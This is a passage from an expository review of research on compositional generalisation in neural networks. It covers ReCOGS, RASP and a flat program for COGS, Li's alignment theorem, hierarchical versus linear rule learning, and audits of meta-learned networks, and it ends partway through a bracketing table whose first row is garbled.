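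### What ReCOGS changes

In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts kept the English sentences of COGS but rewrote the logical forms. "A hedgehog ate the cake" now becomes:

- `hedgehog(1); *cake(4); eat(2) AND agent(2, 1) AND theme(2, 4)`

The meaning is the same as before. An answer now counts as correct if its statements match the right ones in any order and under any consistent renumbering. The main version of ReCOGS uses random numbers, which give no clue to word order. Bruns used a variant that keeps the word positions.

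Wu, Manning and Potts made these changes because COGS partly tested things unrelated to meaning. Deeply nested sentences need position numbers higher than any in the training data. If the highest number in training is 47, a network trained from scratch has learned nothing about the symbol for 48. The researchers joined existing training examples end to end, which made the outputs longer without making the nesting deeper. Accuracy on deeper nesting then rose well above all earlier published results.

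The case with modifiers on subjects had a similar problem, since modifiers in the training data appeared only with high position numbers. The researchers added sentences such as "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", in which a different kind of phrase modifies the subject. The transformer's accuracy on subjects with prepositional phrases rose from 0% to 25%, and to 83% when both kinds of modifier shared a label. The researchers also doubt that the original case is fair. Languages often treat subjects and objects differently, so a learner that has seen modifiers only on objects could reasonably infer that subjects do not take them.

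### RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, so that people could write down what a transformer computes without setting its weights by hand. A RASP program works on all positions of a sequence at once. It has four main kinds of operation:

- *Elementwise* operations change the value at each position separately, like the small network in each transformer layer.
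- *Select* compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition, like the pattern that decides which tokens take in information from which others.
- *Aggregate* averages the values at the selected positions. Nothing else in RASP can move information between positions.
- *Selector width* counts the selected positions.

For each letter in a word, a RASP program can select all positions with the same letter and count them, which turns "hello" into 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

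RASP can express both flat and nested solutions. A program that keeps a separate running total for each type of bracket accepts "([)]", because the round brackets balance and so do the square ones. Rejecting it requires checking that the brackets nest properly, and Weiss and colleagues also wrote a RASP program that does this for any number of bracket types. A flat program in RASP therefore does not imply that transformers are limited to flat solutions.

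### The flat program

Bruns's program has four parts:

1. **Tags.** A lookup table gives each word its possible parts of speech and verb types. "Liked" has four possible verb types, for example.
2. **Patterns.** The program compares the tags with 19 patterns, each for one type of simple sentence, such as "the guest smiled", "the girl was painted by a boy" or "Ella sold a customer a car". The matching pattern determines which roles to write and in what order. A determiner with a noun ("the girl") counts the same as a name ("Ella").
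3. **Mask.** When the program looks for the agent, theme or recipient, it ignores any noun that comes straight after a preposition, with or without a determiner in between.
4. **Output loop.** The program runs once for each symbol of the output. Each time, it receives the sentence together with everything it has written so far, counts the nouns, verbs and roles already there, and writes the next symbol.

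Here is how it handles "The baby beside a valve painted the cake", a sentence with a modifier on its subject:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | The | baby | beside | a | valve | painted | the | cake |
| Tag | determiner | noun | preposition | determiner | noun | verb | determiner | noun |
| Noun count after masking | | 1st | | | masked | | | 2nd |

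The sentence matches the pattern "noun phrase, verb, noun phrase", which calls for an agent and then a theme. The first unmasked noun is at position 1 and the second at position 7, so the program writes agent(5, 1) and theme(5, 7). For the modifier, it takes the position just before "beside" (1) and the position of the next noun (4), and writes nmod.beside(1, 4). The rest of the logical form only lists the three nouns and the verb with their positions, as in the hedgehog example.

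Nested modifiers need no extra rule. In "A girl on the stool on the table drew a frog", the loop writes nmod.on(1, 4) for the first preposition and nmod.on(4, 7) for the second, and it could do the same for twelve prepositions. It handles nested clauses similarly, one at a time.

This works because the COGS grammar lets a noun phrase grow only at the right-hand end. A modifier therefore always belongs to the noun just before it, and the program doesn't have to work out whether "on the table" describes the stool or the girl. Nested clauses also come last in their sentences, so the program has nothing to return to when one ends. Programmers call this tail recursion, and a simple loop can always replace it. Clauses in the middle of other clauses would be harder. SLOG includes these, but Bruns did not try the program on it.

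No step of the program treats "the baby beside a valve" as a unit that can fill the same slot as "the baby". In the terms used earlier for "second blue ball", the program relies on a numbered sequence, small unnested chunks and labelled slots. Its output does record what is nested in what, through nmod.on(1, 4) and nmod.on(4, 7) together. But any correct answer to the task records this, so the output doesn't show that the program built a tree.

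The program needs Bruns's mask for the training data as well as for the difficult test case. The training data include "A horse gave the cake beside a table to the mouse". Without the mask, the program would count the table as the third noun and make it the recipient.

### Scores

The program got all 3,000 sentences in the ordinary test set right. The table compares its scores on the generalisation cases with those of transformers that Bruns trained from scratch, using the two-layer design and training scripts from *ReCOGS*. The transformer scores are averages over 20 training runs.

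| Cases | Flat program | Trained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Modifier on the subject | 92.2% | 19.7% |
| More deeply nested modifiers | 100% | 40.2% |
| More deeply nested clauses | 100% | 52.4% |
| Overall | 99.6% | 88.55% |

The program also scored 100% on each of the 18 cases that put a familiar word into a new kind of sentence. These scores mean little, because the lookup table already contained every word's part of speech, which is most of what a learner has to work out in these cases. Bruns acknowledges this, and was interested in the three structural cases. Bruns attributes the missing 7.8% to a mistake made while rushing to write the program in two weeks, rather than to a limit of the flat approach.

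The structural scores show that a system can solve COGS-style sentences, including those nested twelve deep, without hierarchical structure, so a high score on this benchmark does not show that a network builds trees. Kim and Linzen's remark about finite-state machines already implied this in principle, and Bruns's program shows how a transformer could solve such sentences without building a tree.

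### Attraction errors

Linguists use the term attraction for agreement errors like "The coat with the ripped cuffs by the orange balls were". Bruns expected a flat system with no rule for skipping nouns after prepositions to make a similar error by taking the noun closest to the verb as the agent. In "The baby beside a valve painted the cake", it would take the valve as the painter. One of the trained transformers made exactly this mistake.

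To see how common it was, Bruns examined a narrow class of errors from ten trained transformers. Each sentence had a modifier on the subject, only one verb, and an agent to the left of that verb, and exactly one part of the output was wrong. Of the 767 such errors, 765 concerned the agent, and in 740 of those (96.7%) the transformer had chosen the nearest noun to the left of the verb. In 22 of these errors the subject had two nested modifiers, as in the sentence about the girl, the stool and the table, and the transformer always chose the closer of the two wrong nouns.

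The match is striking, but this class of errors is small. Ten transformers with an average accuracy of 19.7% on 1,000 sentences each would make about 8,000 errors, and the class covers roughly a tenth of them. Bruns acknowledges that outputs with several mistakes are common and that the analysis does not explain them. Seven of the ten transformers followed the prediction every time, but one did so in only 76% of cases.

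The prediction doesn't quite follow from the program, either. In the code Bruns prints, the program counts unmasked nouns from left to right, so deleting the mask would leave the baby as the agent and make the valve the theme. The transformers' errors fit a slightly different flat rule, which fills each slot with the noun nearest to the verb. They would also fit a wrong tree, because a network that grouped "a valve painted the cake" into a clause would make the same mistake.

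Bruns tested the idea on another construction. The training data contain sentences like "Liam gave the monkey a chalk in the container". Bruns made 328 test sentences by moving the modifier, as in "Liam gave the monkey in the container a chalk". A system that treats "the monkey in the container" like any other noun phrase should handle them easily. The transformers averaged 13%, with large differences between runs.

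Adding these sentences to the training data barely helped with modified subjects. Accuracy was 22%, which is not significantly different from 19.7%. Adding a third or fourth layer did not help either. The transformers had apparently learned neither the tree rule, that a noun phrase plus a modifier is again a noun phrase, nor Bruns's flat rule of skipping nouns after prepositions, because either rule would have carried over from recipients to subjects. These results are good evidence that the transformers did not learn a general rule for modifiers, but they are not much evidence about whether the rules they did learn were flat.

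### A theorem that seems to require hierarchy

Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, proves a theorem that looks hard to reconcile with Bruns's program. It gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a guarantee that a network which gets every training example right will also get every test example right. The condition has two parts:

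- **Structural alignment.** The network's steps must match the "true compositional hierarchy" of the task.
- **Unambiguous and minimal representations.** On the training data, each intermediate value in the network must correspond to exactly one intermediate value in the true computation, and the other way round.

Li's example uses exclusive or (XOR), written ⊕, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The task is to compute

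y = (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ x₃

Training covers six of the eight possible inputs: 000, 001, 010, 011, 101 and 111. The test inputs are 100 and 110. Li builds a network that computes a value h from x₁ and x₂, then computes the answer from h and x₃. The correct intermediate value z = x₁ ⊕ x₂ is either 0 or 1, so h should also take two values.

Suppose instead that h took a different value for each of the four pairs (x₁, x₂). The network could still fit the training data, but the value for (1, 0) would appear there only with x₃ = 1, and the test input 100 combines it with x₃ = 0. In this case h would carry too much information, but it can also carry too little. If 001 and 011 are removed from training, the network can fit the remaining four examples by storing only x₂ in h, which does not determine x₁ ⊕ x₂.

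Li's two-step network, with added noise and a penalty that pushed h towards as few values as possible, got both test inputs right in all 25 runs. An ordinary network that received all three bits at once got both wrong every time. The two-step network also failed without the noise and the penalty.

### Is the true hierarchy unique?

XOR is associative, so (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ x₃ and x₁ ⊕ (x₂ ⊕ x₃) always give the same answer, and Li notes that other decompositions are possible. In the theorem, a decomposition counts as a valid reference if it gives the right answer for every example and if, at test, no step receives a combination of inputs that it did not receive in training. One can check the alternatives against the six training examples:

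| Decomposition | What the test inputs require | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ x₃ | Only combinations seen in training | Yes |
| x₁ ⊕ (x₂ ⊕ x₃) | Only combinations seen in training | Yes |
| (x₁ ⊕ x₃) ⊕ x₂ | x₁ = 1 with x₃ = 0, never seen in training | No |
| Count the ones, then check whether the count is odd | Counts of one and two, both seen in training | Yes, if order is ignored |

The second decomposition would give a network the same guarantee as the first if the network computed x₂ ⊕ x₃ first and kept only two intermediate values, because all four combinations of x₂ and x₃ occur in training with x₁ = 0. The third computes the same function and fails only because of which examples Li withheld. The fourth has no bracketing. It qualifies if one treats 100 and 010 as the same input to the counting step, which Li allows for operations such as addition, where order doesn't matter.

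So this example has no single true hierarchy. The function and the training set together determine which decompositions qualify, and a flat one can be among them.

### Do the two results conflict?

A network can satisfy Li's theorem without building a tree of phrases, because Li's "hierarchy" is a much broader category that covers graphs of computing steps in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. The theorem requires only that some valid reference structure exists. To prove that alignment is necessary, Li assumes that generalisation can be guaranteed only if every step's test inputs occurred in training, and then uses the network's own computation as the reference. Any network that meets this assumption and answers correctly is therefore aligned with a "true" structure, because that structure is its own. Li also states that the structure can be one program for the whole task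 instead of a separate parse tree for each sentence.

Li's treatment of SCAN uses a flat structure. The network gives each word one code for its syntax and another for its meaning. The sequence of syntax codes determines which input word each output action comes from, and that word's meaning code determines the action. Li proves that when the codes are as simple as possible, "jump" gets the same syntax code as "run", "walk" and "look", so the network handles it correctly in new commands. The computation has no nested phrases and resembles Bruns's tags and patterns. For COGS, Li discusses a system that uses a parse tree, but presents this as only one way to meet the condition.

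It is less clear whether Bruns's program fully meets Li's condition. On a sentence with twelve nested modifiers, its counters reach values they never reach on the training sentences. One would have to divide the program into very small steps to say that each step had already received all its inputs on the training sentences. But the theorem is about when success in training guarantees success at test, and Bruns's program was correct without any training. Li also mentions that a network could start with the right weights.

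### What a transformer can do and what it learns

Bruns's program is weak evidence about trained networks. Bruns wrote it with knowledge of the grammar, ran it in the RASP interpreter instead of converting it into transformer weights, and could not yet say how many layers it would need. Weiss and colleagues found that transformers trained on a task only occasionally arrive at the RASP solution. One of their transformers reached 99.9% accuracy with the intended method, but they had trained it to reproduce the program's attention patterns as well as its answers.

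The gap between what transformers can represent and what they learn can be large even for simple tasks. Computing XOR over a longer string of bits means determining whether the number of ones is odd. Bruns reports that Chiang and Cholak constructed a transformer by hand that can just barely do this, with less and less confidence as the string grows, but found that transformers did not learn to do it from examples. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn* (2023) therefore introduces RASP-L, a mostly more restricted version of RASP that is meant to capture what transformers learn as well as what they can represent. Bruns used the original RASP, so the program's existence does not make it likely that training would find it.

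The task is also much easier than handling ordinary English. Nineteen patterns cover all the simple sentences in COGS, the program stops working on sentences outside the grammar, and its numbering of positions limits sentence length. A flat system for ordinary English would need far more patterns and a way to resolve ambiguous attachments, which COGS doesn't contain. Bruns leaves open whether much deeper networks, or ones pretrained on ordinary text, learn trees where these small transformers did not.

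## When a flat rule and a hierarchical rule both fit the training data, which do networks learn?

Flat and hierarchical systems can both solve COGS, so researchers also use a design that distinguishes between them. They train a network on examples that fit both a flat rule and a hierarchical rule, then test it on sentences where the two rules give different answers. The design doesn't assume hierarchical structure, since the network could learn either rule.

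### Yes/no questions

English speakers turn "My walrus does move" into a question by moving the auxiliary verb "does" to the front. If a sentence has two auxiliaries, a learner has to know which one to move. Two possible rules are:

- Linear: move the first auxiliary in the sentence.
- Hierarchical: move the auxiliary of the main clause.

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, give these examples:

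| | Training sentence | Test sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | My walrus does move the dogs that do wait. | My walrus who doesn't sing does move. |
| Linear rule | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? |
| Hierarchical rule | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? |

The first auxiliary in the training sentence belongs to the main clause, so both rules move it. In the test sentence, the first auxiliary is inside "who doesn't sing", a relative clause describing the walrus, so the linear rule moves the wrong auxiliary.

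The linguist Noam Chomsky used this case to argue that children have an inborn preference for hierarchical rules. Children consistently form such questions correctly, although they rarely hear sentences that distinguish the two rules. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, cite an estimate that these make up under 0.1% of the sentences addressed to children, and their own count gave 0.22%.

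Most studies of networks use a dataset of 100,000 artificial training examples from *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020). In half of them the network turns a statement into a question, and in the other half it copies the statement unchanged. The copied statements include ones like "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", so training includes this kind of sentence but never the matching question.

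Researchers usually score only the first word of the question. A network that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% on the test sentences, and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%. Guessing among "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't" gives 25%.

### Tense reinflection

In this task, the network changes a sentence from past to present tense. English past-tense verbs are the same for singular and plural subjects, so the network has to work out which noun the present-tense verb should agree with. The linear rule picks the most recent noun, and the hierarchical rule picks the subject.

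- Training: "My zebra by the yak swam" becomes "My zebra by the yak swims" under both rules.
- Test: "My zebras by the yak swam" becomes "My zebras by the yak swims" under the linear rule and "My zebras by the yak swim" under the hierarchical rule.

The linear answer is an attraction error, like the ones that Bruns found in transformers trained on ReCOGS.

### Longer training

McCoy and colleagues tested several kinds of recurrent network on both tasks. Many design choices affected which rule a network learned, including some with no obvious connection to hierarchy. But only networks whose computations followed a tree supplied by the researchers consistently learned the hierarchical rule. Petty and Frank (2021) and Mueller and colleagues (2022) reported that transformers trained from scratch also tended to learn the linear rule.

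In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argued that these studies had stopped training too early. Researchers often stop when a network no longer improves on the kinds of sentence it was trained on. At that point, Murty and colleagues' transformers averaged below 40% on the new questions and below 50% on the new tense sentences. The researchers kept training for 300,000 steps in total, and average accuracy rose to around 80%, with several networks almost perfect. They call this late change structural grokking, after "grokking", which means generalisation that appears long after a network has fitted its training data.

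Among transformers with two to ten layers, those of intermediate depth succeeded most often. The earlier studies had used either one to three layers or twelve.

### The training objective

Ahuja and colleagues noticed that the studies also differed in their training objective. The earlier ones had trained transformers to produce an output from a given input, whereas Murty and colleagues had used language modelling, in which the network predicts every word, including those in the input, from the words before it. Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on the two English tasks, German questions, passive sentences and a simplified agreement task.

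| Objective | What the network predicts | Accuracy on new kinds of sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | Every word of input and output | About 76% on English questions and on tense, close to 100% on German questions and passives |
| Sequence-to-sequence | The output, using separate parts of the network to read and write | Good on tense, much worse on the other tasks |
| Prefix language modelling | The output, using a single network | Good on passives, at best 60% on English questions |
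| Classification | Only the word in question, such as the auxiliary to move | Often poor |
| Cloze completion | Words masked in the output | Often poor |

Almost all of these networks were close to perfect on familiar kinds of sentence. For English questions, the researchers also varied the depth, the width and the number of attention heads (parts of a layer that each separately control which tokens exchange information). No other training objective did as well as language modelling. The 60% came from a 12-layer prefix model, which generalised perfectly by the end of three of its five training runs.

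Training on the question task lasted 300,000 steps under every objective, so a long training run is not enough by itself, and early stopping does not fully explain the earlier failures.

The copied statements may be part of the reason. A network that receives the whole statement can copy it word by word without any grammar. A language model also has to predict the statement, and in "My walruses who the dog does like do move" it can only predict "do" rather than "does" by connecting it to "walruses". So the examples are ambiguous about how to form questions, but not about agreement within statements. Agreement can't be the whole explanation, because past-tense verbs don't show it and language modelling did well on tense too.

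Scoring only the first word may also make networks look more hierarchical than they are. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025) measured the probability a network gave to each rule's first word and to its complete question. An ordinary transformer favoured the hierarchical rule on the first word but the linear rule on the complete question. The researchers then added a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first and so suits nested phrases. The best of these networks gave the correct complete question an average probability of 32%, compared with a typical 0% in earlier work. The networks had only about 200,000 parameters, so much larger ones might behave differently.

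### Both rules in one network

Ahuja and colleagues also looked for the two rules inside a transformer partway through training, when it scored 30% on new questions. They switched off some of its attention heads without changing any weights, and chose which heads to keep in three ways:

- To preserve performance on the training data. About 80% of the heads proved unnecessary, and accuracy on new questions fell to 23%.
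- To give hierarchical answers on a 1% sample of the new questions. The remaining network scored 100% on new questions.
- To fit the training data while avoiding hierarchical answers on that sample. The remaining network scored 0% on new questions and still 100% on familiar ones.

Both smaller networks could still be found late in training, even when the complete network mostly gave hierarchical answers. When the researchers added 10,000 training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, the smaller network that followed the linear rule disappeared.

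The researchers used test questions to choose the heads, so the selection process might have created the rules. But pruning an untrained network produced nothing better than chance, and in a network trained with examples that fit only the linear rule, they could not find a set of heads that was perfect on both familiar and new questions. So training does seem to have put something like both rules into the network. However, "hierarchical" here describes only the smaller network's answers. In networks with one head per layer, the method on average found neither rule, although the complete networks averaged 70% on new questions.

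### When is the hierarchical grammar simpler?

Ahuja and colleagues suggest that transformers generalise hierarchically when a hierarchical grammar is the best explanation of the whole dataset. They measure this with Bayes' rule:

p(grammar | data) ∝ p(data | grammar) × p(grammar)

The first factor on the right is the likelihood, which measures how well the grammar fits the data. The second is the prior, which is higher for simpler grammars. Each extra category or rule at least halves the prior.

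They applied this to the simplified agreement task, in which the network completes phrases such as "my zebras by the yak" with a verb. Four grammars competed:

- A context-free grammar, which builds phrases out of smaller phrases and makes the verb agree with its subject.
- A regular grammar, which produces words from left to right and makes the verb agree with the most recent noun.
- A memorised list of sentence types, where a type is a sequence of word classes such as determiner, singular noun, verb.
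- A one-state grammar, in which any word class can follow any other.

The table gives logarithms of the probabilities, so values closer to zero are better.

| Grammar | Prior, 120 types | Likelihood, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Regular | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| Memorised list | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
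| One-state | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

With 120 sentence types, the regular grammar fits slightly better than the context-free one but scores worse overall because it needs 63 rules instead of 38. With 12 types, the one-state grammar scores best. Transformers followed the same pattern, choosing the hierarchically correct verb almost every time when trained on 120 types and about half the time when trained on 12.

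Two datasets provide little evidence for a general law, and Ahuja and colleagues say they have shown only a correlation. The context-free grammar's lead also shrank from 229 to 67 when they searched automatically for simpler versions of both grammars.

The comparison also changes both the agreement rule and the type of grammar. The larger grammars each produce only 180 sentence types, and a regular grammar can produce any finite set, so one could write a regular grammar in which verbs agree with their subjects. The researchers did not build one. The result therefore favours the context-free grammar over a regular grammar with the linear rule, but it does not show that subject agreement requires nesting.

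### Training data and random seeds

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, traced the choice of rule to the statements that networks were trained to copy. They distinguished right-branching statements, such as "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", from centre-embedded ones, such as "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", where one clause interrupts another. They kept the question examples consistent with both rules, varied the mixture of statements, and trained 50 transformers on each mixture, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples.

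| Copied statements | Result on new questions |
|---|---|
| All right-branching | About 25%, the level of guessing |
| 99% right-branching, 1% centre-embedded | Consistently 0%, the linear rule |
| 10% right-branching, 90% centre-embedded | Stable networks split between 0% and 100% |
| All centre-embedded | Strong preference for the hierarchical rule |

The 25% score suggests that networks need to see some centre-embedded sentences before they can apply either rule to them. The failure of networks that never saw any is therefore weak evidence that networks tend to learn the linear rule.

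The variety of syntax trees mattered as well as the proportion of each type. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded but had fewer than five different trees, networks handled the structures they had seen but failed to extend the rule to dissimilar ones. With at least 50 different trees, they reliably learned the hierarchical rule. With numbers in between, accuracy on new questions often rose and fell during training, while accuracy on familiar ones stayed perfect.

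Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 80 transformers per setting. Average accuracy jumped from near zero to 80% when centre-embedded sentences reached 10% of the training data, but the individual networks had split into two groups, one at 0% and the other at 80 to 100%. Even when all the training sentences were centre-embedded, some networks learned the linear rule. With 90% centre-embedded sentences, three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy, while most six-layer networks reached 100% and some scored 0%.

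An average such as Ahuja and colleagues' 76%, taken over five training runs, may therefore not describe any individual network. Reporting how many networks learned each rule is more informative.

### Ordinary text

These datasets all have tiny vocabularies and simple grammars. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) made an ambiguous dataset from Wikipedia by removing deeply embedded sentences and sentences with a noun between the subject and its verb. They trained transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 in two stages of 50 million tokens each, and froze the layers in the second stage.

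After two stages of training on ambiguous English, the networks chose the right verb form in 56% of artificial test pairs, where chance is 50%. When half of the first stage consisted of sentences that favour the hierarchical rule, the score was 61.5%. The same change raised the score on naturally occurring sentences from 61% to 70%. Each figure is an average of only three networks.

The benefit almost vanished when the same English words had different token codes in the second stage. This suggests that the networks' knowledge of agreement was tied to particular tokens, although freezing the layers also made it harder for the networks to adapt.

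Ordinary text normally contains some of the evidence that Yamaguchi and colleagues removed. Yang and colleagues trained networks on text closer in amount and kind to what a child experiences, and tested four grammatical phenomena, including yes/no questions. The networks could generalise above chance from 10 million words, but they improved less efficiently than children as the amount of text grew.

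### Rules outside the comparison

DuSell and Cotterell point out that the linear and hierarchical rules are only two of many. A flat rule can also give all the "hierarchical" answers. For questions like those above, one such rule is to ignore the next auxiliary after each "who" or "that", then move the first remaining auxiliary to the front. In "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", this skips "doesn't" and moves "does" without grouping "my walrus who doesn't sing" into a phrase. The rule works much like Bruns's mask for nouns after prepositions. In the tense examples, making the main verb agree with the first noun also works. A score of 100% therefore rules out the linear rule under test, but not flat rules in general.

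Networks sometimes adopt rules that researchers didn't plan to compare. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to nest properly. On new strings, a few one-layer networks instead accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. They did not use this rule on strings like those in training, where it would often have given the wrong answer.

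The same researchers examined 79 question-forming transformers that differed essentially only in their random seeds. In 59 of them, at least one attention head in the first three layers focused on the main clause's auxiliary just before the network wrote the question. About 76% of these 59 networks followed the hierarchical rule on new questions, compared with roughly 40% of the rest (calculated from the published figures). But disabling those heads changed average accuracy on new questions by less than one percentage point. Other heads may have compensated, so this doesn't prove that the disabled heads were irrelevant, but attention to the right word is not enough to show how a network chooses it.

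Other studies look inside pretrained models. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how models process these two kinds of grammar. Researchers have also intervened on the activations of GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, during question formation and tense reinflection.

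## How can a high score be audited?

Most of the networks described so far learned a single grammar or task. Meta-learning for compositionality (MLC) trains a network on many small invented grammars, so that it learns to work out a new grammar from a few examples. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) presented a network trained this way as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. The network scored about as well as people, and other researchers have since examined what it had to do to get that score.

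### Meta-learning for compositionality

Each grammar comes in an episode, with 14 study examples that show an input and its output, and up to ten queries that show only the input. Four of the words stand for colours, and three are functions that repeat or rearrange colours. The grammar that Lake and Baroni gave to people worked like this:

- dax → RED, wif → GREEN, lug → BLUE
- dax fep → RED RED RED ("thrice")
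- wif blicket dax → GREEN RED GREEN ("surround")
- dax kiki lug → BLUE RED ("after")

Functions can combine. In "wif blicket dax kiki lug", the word "kiki" swaps "wif blicket dax" with "lug", which gives BLUE GREEN RED GREEN.

The network is a transformer with about 1.4 million parameters. It receives the query and all the study examples as one input. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 episodes and then froze its weights, so at test it could learn a new grammar only from the study examples.

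The 25 human participants gave the correct output 80.7% of the time. The best network got 100% of queries right when the researchers took its most probable answer, and 82.4% when they sampled answers from its output probabilities. It also made some of the same errors as people, such as translating word by word as if every word stood for a colour. Lake and Baroni had put such errors into the training data at roughly the human rate, which makes the resemblance less impressive.

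A variant of the method got over 99% on the lexical cases of COGS, but 0% on its three structural cases and on the SCAN test with longer outputs. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method succeeds when a new episode is like the training episodes, but does not by itself let a standard network handle kinds of episode it was not trained on. The value of a high score therefore depends on how much the test episodes differ from the training episodes.

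### Three levels of evidence

Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, distinguish three levels of evidence, from weakest to strongest:

1. **Benchmark evidence** is accuracy on test items drawn from the same source as the training data.
2. **Behavioural evidence** shows whether the network still applies the rules when researchers change the structure of the items in controlled ways.
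3. **Grammar-level evidence** is an explicit grammar that researchers recover from the network's internal computations and that accounts for its answers.

Bruns's flat program showed for COGS that good behaviour cannot replace grammar-level evidence. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) points out that Fodor and Pylyshyn defined compositionality as a property of representations. But if a network's behaviour shows that it does not apply a rule consistently, that is enough to reject the claim that it does, without examining its internals.

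Willkomm and colleagues collected benchmark and behavioural evidence on a transformer and an LSTM that they had trained, and on three transformers that Lake and Baroni had released. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for the transformer that Willkomm and colleagues trained.

### What was new in the test set?

The transformer answered 95.2% of 2,000 queries from 200 validation grammars correctly, about the same as the released networks. Lake and Baroni made sure that no validation grammar matched a training grammar, even with its rules reordered. But a grammar could still count as new if it differed from a training grammar only in that "dax" meant red instead of blue.

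Willkomm and colleagues therefore ignored the particular words and colours and compared the forms of the three function rules:

| Function rules in the validation grammar | Grammars |
|---|---|
| All three forms occur together in a training grammar | 178 |
| Familiar forms in a new combination | 21 |
| At least one form that never occurs in training | 1 |

In 147 of the 178 familiar grammars, the rules are also in a familiar order. The order matters because it determines which rule applies first when several could.

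The queries were also mostly simple. About three quarters of the training queries applied at most one function, and the validation queries had nearly the same distribution of lengths and depths. Accuracy was above 99% on queries with no function, but 74% on queries whose outermost function combined two strings of any length.

The network had not simply memorised the answers, because it had to infer each word's meaning from the study examples. A transformer trained without these examples got only about 6% right. So the 95.2% score is good evidence that the network can put new words into familiar patterns, but weak evidence that it can handle new patterns.

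### Longer queries

As queries lengthened from two to eight words, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5%. At nine words, one more than the training maximum, it was 16.3%. The researchers kept the correct outputs within the familiar limit of eight colours, and the network could still reproduce at least 99% of the study examples. Accuracy also fell from two to eight words when they kept the grammar and the study examples the same.

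Lake and Baroni's caveat doesn't obviously apply to this decline, because training included queries of up to eight words, though only 8% of them had six or more.

Some of the difficulty apparently comes from keeping track of a long flat list rather than from combining functions. In a control test, the network only had to translate strings of colour words, with no function words, word by word. With eight words, it got 98.8% right when all the words were the same but only 64.0% when they varied.

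Comparing queries of the same length is more informative about structure. The researchers demonstrated a function that swaps the strings on either side of it, then tested it in seven-word queries. The network got 74 to 78% right when one of the strings was a single word, and 36 to 51% when both were longer.

### New rule forms

The researchers also replaced one rule in a grammar with a rule of a different form and demonstrated the new rule in the study examples. In this table, a function's arguments are the words it applies to.

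| Rule in the study examples | Study examples reproduced | New queries correct |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar form, one argument | 100% | 94% |
| Familiar form, two arguments | 100% | 95% |
| Function word first, one argument | 91% | 45% |
| Function word first, two arguments | 69% | 13% |
| Three arguments | 100% | 34% |
| Two arguments, the second ignored | 100% | 31% |

When the network could not reproduce the study examples, it may have failed to take in the rule. But it reproduced every example of the three-argument rule and still answered only a third of the new queries correctly.

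The network failed even on a rule that leaves its argument unchanged. In training, the output of a rule referred to its arguments between two and eight times. For example, "dax fep" → RED RED RED refers to "dax" three times. When "dax fep" meant RED, the network's accuracy was 0% on queries that applied the rule to a single word, and it usually wrote the colour twice.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found the same failure in a released network, which also could not learn to repeat a word nine times. They then trained a new network on rules with two to eight references, leaving out those with four, and it could not reliably use a rule with four. One can defend the original claim by saying these rules were unlike the ones in training, but then the network has learned something much narrower than how to infer rules from examples.

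Willkomm and colleagues contrast these failures with 19 rules that paired a familiar kind of input with an output pattern used in training only with other kinds of input. The network scored 95% on these rules and 96% on comparable familiar ones. They interpret this as successful recombination, but also note that study examples of these rules look the same as examples of rules from training, so only the hidden grammar was new. The result is therefore weak evidence that the network can recombine parts of rules.

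None of these studies tested people on the altered rules, so the results do not directly refute the claim that the network is *human-like*. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better than the network, which is plausible.

### Chains of two rules

The most important failure involves two rules of familiar forms. One function, f, swaps the strings on either side of it, and another, g, leaves them in order. In the query "a f b g c f d", the letters a to d stand for colour words, and capital letters stand for their colours. There are five ways to bracket it:

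| Bracketing | Output |
|---|---|
|  f d] | D B C A |
| [a f [[b g c] f d]] | D B C A |
| [[a f b] g [c f d]] | B A D C |
| [a f [b g [c f d]]] | B D C A |
| [[[a f b] g c] f d] | D B A C |

The hidden grammar used the first bracketing. Willkomm and colleagues checked that any grammar of the kind used in training would also give D B C A if it fitted the study examples.

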